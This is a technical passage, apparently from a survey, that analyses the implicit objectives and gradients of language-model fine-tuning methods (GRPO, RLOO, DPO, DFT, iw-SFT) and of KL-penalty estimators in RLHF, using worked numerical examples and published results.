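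The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained base model in seven of eight comparisons. RLOO and GRPO have a different $h$, so the results support logarithmic weighting, which rejection sampling already provided.

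The paper suggests that GRPO loses diversity because its weight rises again as $p$ approaches 1. Another possible explanation is that GRPO gives hard prompts less weight than MaxRL does. The paper compares the weights using GRPO's large-group formula, which has no upper limit as $p$ approaches zero. With a finite group of size $G$, GRPO's weight levels off at $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.9 for 16 answers, while the practical version of MaxRL reaches a weight of 15.

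### Group means, RLOO and GRPO

Many implementations subtract the mean reward of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. RLOO leaves that reward out. For a group of size $G$ with mean reward $\bar r$,

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

so subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantage times $(G-1)/G$. With one right answer out of four, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25 in one version and 1 and −0.33 in the other. The ratio is ¾ for every answer and any rewards, so at a fixed group size the two methods have the same gradient on every batch, up to that factor. Both agree with REINFORCE only in the expected gradient.

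The same algebra resolves the earlier doubt about Opal's classification of RLOO. Gaikwad calls RLOO "group-dependent", which would be right only if the group size changed during training. The advantages of two answers differ by $\frac{G}{G-1}(r_a - r_b)$, which depends on no other reward. With the rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 from the GRPO witness, the difference is 0.53 in every group of four. An individual RLOO advantage does vary with the rest of the group, but only through the baseline, which cancels from the difference. Gaikwad puts the other policy-gradient methods outside Opal's scope, and putting RLOO there too would have been more consistent.

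In GRPO, the gap between a right answer's advantage and a wrong one's depends on how many answers in the group are right. In a group of four, the gap is 2.31 if one or three answers are right, and 2 if two are right. This is compatible with the fixed objective derived above because the gap varies between single batches, while the objective comes from averaging over groups. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so the probability of each possible group depends only on $p$, and averaging over groups leaves a function of $p$. Because the gap varies, GRPO's $h$ is a curve, whereas RLOO's constant gap gives a straight line.

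GRPO's fixed objective also depends on having only two reward values. In large groups, GRPO's expected step is the gradient of the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If answers can earn partial credit, policies with the same mean reward can have different $\sigma$. A policy could then raise its mean by a small amount $\delta$ while $\sigma = 0.5$, narrow the spread to $\sigma = 0.25$ at a constant mean, lower the mean by $\delta$, and widen the spread again at a constant mean. If GRPO maximised some objective, its value would rise by $2\delta$ in the first stage, fall by $4\delta$ in the third, and not change in the other two. This would leave the value $2\delta$ lower even though the policy is back where it started, so no such objective exists. RLOO avoids this problem because it always maximises the expected reward.

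### The claim that GRPO is secretly DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, put their main claim in the subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". They argue that GRPO works because it contains an implicit contrast between good and bad answers, not because large groups give accurate advantages. For right-or-wrong rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) both derive such a contrast. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the group is right, GRPO's step is

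$$\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the averages of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the right and wrong answers. DPO's gradient is also a weighted difference between a preferred and a rejected response, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* concludes that the two methods are equivalent "up to positive weighting".

That is too weak to count as equivalence. The exponential preference loss would pass the same test, although it weights mislabelled pairs very differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.038 in the worked example to 0.005 at a margin of 3. GRPO's weight depends only on how many answers in the group are right, so a pair the policy already separates well counts as much as any other. GRPO's contrast also has no reference policy, and it uses freshly sampled answers rather than stored pairs.

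Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) present a closer combination in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, applying a link function to DPO's score $u$ for each fresh answer. With one such link, the weight of an above-average answer contains $\sigma(-u)$, so the weight shrinks as the policy learns.

With two answers per prompt, the case that Wu, Ma and colleagues emphasise, GRPO and RLOO agree on every batch if rewards are right-or-wrong. In both methods, the step is zero if both answers are right or both are wrong, and otherwise the advantages are +1 and −1. Both methods maximise $p$. This also conflicts with the abstract's statement that group size affects only the estimate of the objective. The table gives GRPO's exact weight $h'(p)$ for several group sizes.

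| Answers per prompt | At $p = 0.1$ or 0.9 | At $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| 16 | 2.85 | 1.93 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 2 |

Moving from 16 answers to two removes the extra weight on hard and easy prompts, so it changes the objective. The paper reports that the small groups kept 98.1% of the performance with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. (The first version of the abstract had described the performance as "on par".) This is evidence that a setting with less compute can work and that the change in $h$ mattered little in those experiments, but it isn't evidence about DPO.

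Small groups work less well on hard prompts. At $p = 0.1$, only 18% of groups of two contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 81% of groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns about this and recommends groups of two for pass rates of 30–70%. But it also repeats the subtitle's claim, calling the two-answer case "essentially a DPO-style contrastive loss".

### Clipping and response length

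The full GRPO objective, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes it, contains more than an advantage. It also has a KL penalty, whose gradient depends on how the code estimates it, and it replaces $\log\pi_\theta$ with a clipped ratio. For each token, $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The objective uses

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

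where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the given range. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a right answer has an advantage of 0.75. If its ratio reaches 1.25, the second term is smaller and constant, so the token no longer has a gradient. With an upper limit of 1.3, it would still have one.

These variants have the same gradient if training makes one update per batch with answers from the current policy. Every ratio is then 1, which is inside any clipping range, so clipping has no effect, and the gradient of $\rho$ is $\nabla\log\pi$. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) leaves clipping out of its analysis for this reason. If a developer splits a batch into several updates, only the first has ratios of 1, and the variants' gradients can differ after that. Yao and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, and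 suggest regularising the updates and deliberately shaping the training data.

Averaging over tokens, however, changes the gradient even when every ratio is 1. The original GRPO objective divides each answer's sum over tokens by the number of tokens, $|y|$, so the effective advantage is $\hat A/|y|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.25, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Their effective advantages are −0.0025 and −0.00025, so training pushes the short answer down ten times as hard. Training also pushes a right answer up harder if it is short.

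No choice of $h$ can reproduce this effect. Moving probability from a short wrong answer to a long one leaves $p$ unchanged, so a function of $p$ has no gradient in that direction. With length averaging, the expected gradient shifts probability toward the long answer, which could make a model's wrong answers longer over time.

Some libraries instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* describes this as the standard loss in commonly used packages. All the answers in a group then have the same divisor, so a long wrong answer is no longer directly favored over a short one in the same group. Length still has a weaker effect, because a long answer reduces the weight of its whole group, and prompts that need long answers therefore count for less.

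Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, leaving the reward minus the group mean. This is a real change to GRPO. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, however, Dr. GRPO is a rewriting of RLOO that differs only by a constant factor, and it maximises $p$.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports pass@k for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, with $k$ from 1 to 256. Averaged over $k$, Dr. GRPO was ahead by 0.5, 0.8 and 4.2 points in three sets of results. Dr. GRPO changes how GRPO handles both length and standard deviation, so these figures don't show which change was responsible.

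### A reward with the gradient of a Brier score

A reinforcement-learning reward can also have the same expected gradient as a supervised loss. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, October 2026) trains a model that chooses between listed options without generating text. Its loss adds cross-entropy to the Brier score, $\sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2$, where $q_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The paper mentions that Jev, a commercial model of the same type, reportedly learned through reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. That training could still have the same objective as a Brier score.

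To see how, sample an option $k$ from the model and give it the reward $2(y_k - q_k)$, with a stop-gradient on $q_k$. The expected policy gradient is

$$\sum_k q_k \cdot 2(y_k - q_k)\,\nabla\log q_k = 2\sum_k (y_k - q_k)\,\nabla q_k$$

which is the gradient of the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first option is right, the rewards are 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. The stop-gradient is essential. If the code also differentiated the reward, the objective would become $2q_c - 2\sum_k q_k^2$, where $c$ is the right option. With two options, that has its maximum at $q_c = 0.75$, so the model would learn to be wrong a quarter of the time.

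The equality holds for the expected gradient but not for each batch, because the reward version depends on which option the model samples. A model like SanSi outputs all the probabilities at once, so it can compute the exact gradient and gains nothing from sampling. A model that writes out its reasoning can't easily compute the total probability of each final answer. It could instead draw two samples, gaining one point for each right answer and losing one point if the two final answers are the same. The expected reward is $2q_c - \sum_k q_k^2$, which is 1 minus the Brier score.

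If only two answers are possible, this reward also has an $h$. The expected reward is $1 - 2(1-p)^2$, which is twice pass@2 minus 1. Its weights are 3.6, 2 and 0.4 at pass probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With three or more answers, the Brier score depends on more than $p$. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give the same $p$ but Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.24, so this reward also affects how the model divides probability among wrong answers.

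## Supervised fine-tuning losses presented as reinforcement learning

The Brier-score example rewrote a supervised loss as a reward. Since 2025, several groups have done the same with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, and some have then changed that loss to fix a fault the rewriting seemed to reveal.

Take a prompt $x$ with one demonstration $y^*$. An SFT step follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$. Multiplying and dividing by the policy's own probabilities gives

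$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^*|x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for every other response. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with reward $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]/\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the equality is exact whenever the demonstration has a positive probability. If that probability is 0.01, one sample in a hundred would match and earn a reward of 100, so the average weight is 1, as in SFT.

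Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, which makes the reward very large when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. *GFT* (2026) repeats the identity and describes SFT as a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance.

The identity can't explain why one kind of training generalises better than another, because it holds equally well if $y^*$ is a wrong answer or random text. The high variance comes from a sampling procedure that nobody runs, since SFT computes the only nonzero term directly. SFT also still uses a fixed dataset, so the model is never rewarded for generating a different solution that also works.

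The reward also depends on the model. Its average over the policy's responses is $\pi_\theta(y^*|x) \times 1/\pi_\theta(y^*|x) = 1$ for every policy, so training can't increase it. SFT instead increases $\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$, which is the logarithmic objective of the previous section with "matches the demonstration" as the check.

A more useful equivalence holds when the model writes its own training data and SFT uses only the valid answers, which is rejection sampling. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that if $N_+$ of $N$ answers are valid, REINFORCE's step is $N_+/N$ times SFT's. This factor is the same for every example in a batch but changes as the model improves, so the two methods take identical steps only if the learning rate changes to compensate. Answers from another source need importance weights.

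### Dynamic Fine-Tuning is the loss −p

Wu and colleagues remove the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), does this for each token:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's next token, given the tokens before it, and sg is a stop-gradient. Since $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, DFT's gradient is $-\sum_t\nabla p_t$, the same on every batch as that of the ordinary loss $-\sum_t p_t$. Wu and colleagues show this in an appendix. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses the ordinary form and calls it "recently popularized".

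The stop-gradient matters, but Wu and colleagues leave it out elsewhere in their paper, where they write the loss as $-p\log p$. Differentiating that whole formula gives the gradient $-(1+\log p)\nabla p$, which changes sign at $p \approx 0.37$. Below that value, training would make the demonstration's tokens less likely.

The loss $-p$ is much older than DFT. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the family

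$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

for image classifiers. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, $-\log p$, which is the usual SFT loss. At $q=1$ it is $1-p$, which is half the mean absolute error and has DFT's gradient. They even describe the method as reweighting each example by the model's current output. Neither Wu and colleagues nor a later paper that uses the same family with $\alpha$ in place of $q$ cites them.

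A model gives each token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. For a loss $f(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, a training step pushes up that token's logit with weight $-f'(p)\,p(1-p)$. For this family, the weight is $p^q(1-p)$.

| Loss | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $-\log p$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $q=0.5$ | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.099 |
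| DFT, or $-p$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| $-p\log p$ without the stop-gradient | 0.081 | −0.117 | −0.036 |

Cross-entropy gives a token with probability 0.01 about ten times the weight of one with probability 0.9, while DFT gives it about a ninth of the weight. No learning rate makes the two losses equivalent. Their optimal policies also differ. If 60% of demonstrations continue a sentence with token $a$ and 40% with $b$, cross-entropy has its minimum at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but $-p$ has its minimum when the model always chooses $a$. The two share an optimum only if the demonstrations never continue the same text in different ways and the model can fit them all.

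DFT also departs from the argument that led to it by weighting each token separately. That argument concerns whole responses, for which the corrected loss is $-\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 would have a weight of about $7\times10^{-10}$. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below its 15.92% before fine-tuning, whereas the token version reached 31.58%. The token version maximises the expected number of tokens the model would guess correctly when given the demonstration up to each point. This is a reasonable goal, but the theory started from a reward for a complete answer.

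### Rewriting other stop-gradient losses

The step from DFT to $-p$ works for any weight that depends only on $p$. A loss $-\mathrm{sg}(w(p))\log p$ has the gradient $-\frac{w(p)}{p}\nabla p$, so the ordinary loss with the same gradient is

$$f(p) = \int_p^1 \frac{w(s)}{s}\,ds$$

With $w(p)=p$, this gives $1-p$. Two other published methods turn out to be known losses after the same treatment. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TALR (Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting) as using the weight $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell = -\log p$ is the token's loss. This weight equals $p^{1/\tau}$, so TALR is generalized cross-entropy with $q = 1/\tau$, apart from a minimum weight of 0.01. TALR recalculates $\tau$ for each batch, so no single value of $q$ describes a whole training run.

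According to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), ProFit gives a token a weight of 1 if its probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The integral is then capped cross-entropy, which stops rising once $p$ falls to the threshold. Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version of their loss, which becomes ProFit's loss as $q$ approaches 0.

The rule fails if the weight depends on anything besides $p$. EAFT weights a token by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely choices, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if one other token has the rest and 1.04 if two tokens share it equally, so the weights differ although $p$ is the same. TrimSFT, from *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026), uses the gap between the logits of the correct token and its strongest competitor,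 and this gap also differs between the two cases. With a stop-gradient on the weight, neither method's update is the gradient of an ordinary loss on the logits. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that EAFT's published loss doesn't specify a stop-gradient, so two programmers could implement it differently.

### When −p beats cross-entropy

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared $-\log p$ with $-p$ in a similar experiment on 67,000 problems from the same dataset. Four models appear in both experiments.

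| Model | SFT (Wu et al.) | DFT (Wu et al.) | $-\log p$ (Li et al.) | $-p$ (Li et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.33 | 11.02 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.82 | 18.15 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.01 | 31.58 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.62 | 37.15 | 22.67 | 36.51 |

DFT and $-p$ score within about a point of each other, as two versions of one loss should, and both score far higher than cross-entropy. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain cross-entropy's lower scores, because Wu and colleagues found DFT ahead at all four learning rates they tried on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

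On other tasks the result can reverse. In Wu and colleagues' own test on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Li and colleagues looked for the boundary by training on several kinds of material:

| Task | Model | $-\log p$ | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
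| Seven low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA, correct labels | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| OpenBookQA, some labels altered | Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0 | 91.6 |

They attribute the pattern to how much the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a token in the training answers was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medicine and at most 0.07 for the puzzles. The logit weights fit this account, since $-p$ gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. In the puzzle experiment, though, the model got worse rather than just learning slowly, and a measure of similarity to the right answer fell from 44.9 to 10.2 after training with $-p$.

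Zhang and Sabuncu had seen a milder version of the same problem in image classifiers trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a classifier trained with mean absolute error reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% in seven.

Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. On OpenBookQA, the model was about 82% accurate before training, and altering some labels reversed the ranking of the losses. Li and colleagues classify the version with correct labels as a "model-weak" task, which is odd given that accuracy. A simpler reading is that $-p$ helps when unlikely tokens are mostly errors or unimportant choices of wording, and hurts when they contain what the model needs to learn.

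Li and colleagues' evidence from general instruction-following is also confounded. In head-to-head comparisons, the $-p$ model won 41% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 57.5% with 14 billion. They present model size as the only change, but they also reduced the learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ and the batch size from 8 to 2.

A result from Li and colleagues counts against the reinforcement-learning explanation of DFT. They kept cross-entropy but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2. The four mathematics models then scored 10.33, 18.65, 32.04 and 38.16, about as well as with the loss $-p$. Ignoring unlikely tokens seems to produce most of the gain, even though the remaining tokens keep the factor $1/p$ that DFT removes.

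Second, DFT beat ordinary SFT by 11.5 points in a setting where its rationale doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generate its own answers and trained it on the correct ones. SFT scored 23.97, DFT 35.43 and GRPO, trained online, 32.00. When the answers come from the model, SFT already begins as a policy gradient, so there is no factor of $1/\pi_\theta$ to correct. DFT's extra weight then favours answers that the model is already likely to produce.

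The formula in DFT is therefore old, but replacing cross-entropy with it changes both the gradients and the optimal policy. Its use in text generation also has a precedent in GOLD, a 2021 method that weights demonstrations by importance. Wu and colleagues object that GOLD assumes each demonstration has the same probability $1/N$ under its unknown source. This assumption makes a response's importance weight $N\pi_\theta$, a constant multiple of DFT's weight for whole responses. It is still valuable to know that $-p$ can nearly double mathematics scores in current language models and can fail badly elsewhere, because nobody could have predicted this from the formula.

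### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two kinds of training by a different route. Suppose a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes candidate answers and a curator keeps those with reward $r=1$, discarding those with $r=0$. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can produce every right answer, the expected reward of a new policy is

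$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\,r(y)\right]$$

For any positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the curated answers, so SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. This result involves a fixed reward and a known source of data, unlike the identity for a single demonstration.

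A bound can still have a different maximum from the quantity it bounds. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives two right answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5. At the start, the bound, including its constant, equals the expected reward of 0.5. SFT moves the policy towards 0.8 and 0.2, the proportions in the curated data, where the bound is 0.85 and the expected reward is 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 also has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is only 0.63. SFT thus preserves the relative proportions of the right answers, even though they don't affect the expected reward.

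Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying each answer's loss by a weight. If the weight is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, recalculated at every step under a stop-gradient, the expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[r(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

This is REINFORCE's expected gradient, estimated from stored answers. When the policy in the example gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, their weights are 2 and 1, so they contribute in a ratio of 8 to 1, as they would in fresh samples, rather than the 4 to 1 of the curated data.

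By the rewriting rule above, the ordinary form of the iw-SFT loss is $-\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The DFT loss has no denominator. If training begins from the reference policy, every iw-SFT weight is 1 and the first step is identical to SFT, whereas DFT immediately gives a token with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.01. Later, iw-SFT increases the weight of whatever has become more likely since training began, even if it is still rare.

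The exact match with $\nabla J$ is hard to preserve in practice. If each token of a 500-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer's weight is about 20,000. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version of iw-SFT with a separate weight for each token, clipped between 0.2 and 1.8. This controls the variance but no longer gives the policy gradient. If people or an unknown model wrote the answers, nobody can calculate the true $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Substituting another model's probabilities effectively gives a higher reward to answers that the real source wrote more often than that model would.

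Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% for iw-SFT on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Wu and colleagues measured 16.46% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a single pass through their own data, so much of the higher score probably comes from the starting model and the data. In their comparison over five benchmarks, iw-SFT beat plain SFT on four of five models. DFT beat iw-SFT on four, but lost by 2.45 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DFT's win on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is doubtful because two tables in the paper give different averages for it, 31.58 and 30.67, against 30.28 for iw-SFT. The single pass may also have put iw-SFT at a disadvantage, since its weights stay at 1 until the policy changes.

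## When equal formulas train differently

The loss $-p\log p$ has the same value for every token with or without its stop-gradient, but the two versions push the probabilities of unlikely tokens in opposite directions. A printed formula therefore doesn't fully determine a training step, which also depends on the optimiser, the model's parameterisation, and how the code handles sampling.

### Three estimators of one penalty

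The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over every possible response. Nobody can compute that for a real language model, so training code estimates it from sampled responses. The usual estimators go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, which is about measuring the divergence and not about training on it. With $u = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, they are

$$k_1 = \log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = \tfrac{1}{u} - 1 + \log u$$

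Suppose there are only two responses. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL divergence is 0.223.

| Estimator | Value on response 1 | Value on response 2 | Average | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0 | −0.347 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | −0.347 | −0.077 |
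| $k_3$ | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | −0.300 | −0.047 |

The gradients are with respect to the first response's logit, and the correct one is −0.347. $k_3$ looks best for measuring the divergence, since its average is right and its two values are close together. But only $k_2$ has the correct gradient when used as a loss, although its average is wrong.

The explanation is the product rule. The average of any estimator $k$ is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,k(y)$, and both factors depend on the parameters, so

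$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

If a programmer uses $k$ as a loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because the sampled responses are already fixed text. The second term accounts for how the policy's choice of responses changes, and the programmer can get it by putting $k$ in the reward as a penalty, under a stop-gradient.

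For $k_1$, the first term is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero. The whole gradient of the KL divergence is therefore the second term, $\mathbb{E}[\log u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$. Differentiating $k_2$ gives exactly $\log u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so $k_2$ as a loss matches $k_1$ in the reward. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1 - 1/u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, whose average is

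$$-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the current policy. In the example, raising the first logit by a small amount raises the first log-probability by half that amount and lowers the second by the same half. The coefficients $1 - 1/u$ are −0.6 and 0.6, so the gradient is $0.5(-0.6)(0.5) + 0.5(0.6)(-0.5) = -0.300$.

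Tang and Munos proved these three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (June 2025), where they use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round. They also show that the penalty from $k_3$ doesn't follow from its having the right average. The estimator $\log u + \lambda(1/u - 1)$, which is $k_3$ when $\lambda = 1$, has the right average for every $\lambda$, but its gradient as a loss is $\lambda$ times the forward KL gradient. In the example, all of these losses have an average value of 0.223, but $\lambda = 0$ gives no penalty and $\lambda = -1$ gives a gradient of +0.300, which would push the policy away from the reference.

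*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) described the match between $k_2$ as a loss and $k_1$ in the reward as "first proven in our work", but Tang and Munos had already derived the same gradient from both. Liu and colleagues add a closer comparison of the coefficients far from the reference. If a response is 100 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, the $k_2$ coefficient, $\log u$, is −4.6, but the $k_3$ coefficient, $1 - 1/u$, is −99. If it is 100 times as likely under the policy, the two are 4.6 and 0.99. So $k_3$ as a loss corrects too strongly when the policy has made a response far less likely than the reference does, and too weakly when it has made one far more likely.

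*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, blames these unbounded weights for noisy updates and unstable training. Its remedy is to multiply $k_3$ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the text. On fresh samples this ratio is 1, so the value of the loss doesn't change. But the ratio has a gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the product rule now gives

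$$\left(\tfrac{1}{u} - 1 + \log u\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{u}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = \log u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works through this calculation. On every fresh sample, the correction multiplies the loss by 1, so the corrected loss has the same value as $k_3$. Its gradient is that of $k_2$, however, so the correction changes the training objective.

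### Does the wrong gradient matter?

The difference matters little near the reference policy, because $\log u$ and $1 - 1/u$ are almost equal when $u$ is close to 1. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a light penalty, and the correct gradient and the $k_3$ loss gave similar curves of reward against KL divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy began far from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while the $k_3$ loss made little progress.

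*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and as a loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using $k_1$ as a loss applies no penalty on average, but some runs became unstable, probably because the term still adds noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at all four values of $\beta$.

Using $k_3$ in the reward can move the policy away from the reference. In the two-response example, suppose the policy gives the first response a probability of only 0.1, while the reference still gives it 0.8. Training should make this response more likely. But $k_3$ is never negative, so it penalizes both responses, and the penalty is larger for the first (4.92) than for the second (0.73). The gradient is +0.377 instead of the correct −0.323, and training moves the policy further from the reference.

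The two stable configurations were $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ as a loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward improved Qwen's scores by a relative 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the improvements were 15.9% and 3.7%. These gains are hard to attribute to the direction of the KL divergence alone. In both configurations, smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores, so a penalty that is effectively weaker at the same $\beta$ would have an advantage. The reward version also penalises whole responses, while the loss version treats each token separately.

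That last difference is a separate error that a correct estimator for single tokens doesn't fix. Suppose a response has two tokens, and both the policy and the reference choose A or B with equal probability as the first token. After A they also agree on the second token, but after B their KL divergence is 1. Choosing B less often would reduce the total penalty, so the penalty's gradient on B's logit is +0.25. A token-by-token loss gives the first token no gradient, because that token's log-ratio is zero. The match between $k_2$ and $k_1$ in the reward therefore holds if $u$ is the ratio for the whole response, as Liu and colleagues assume, but not if the code squares each token's log-ratio separately. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced the divergence faster than any token-by-token version.

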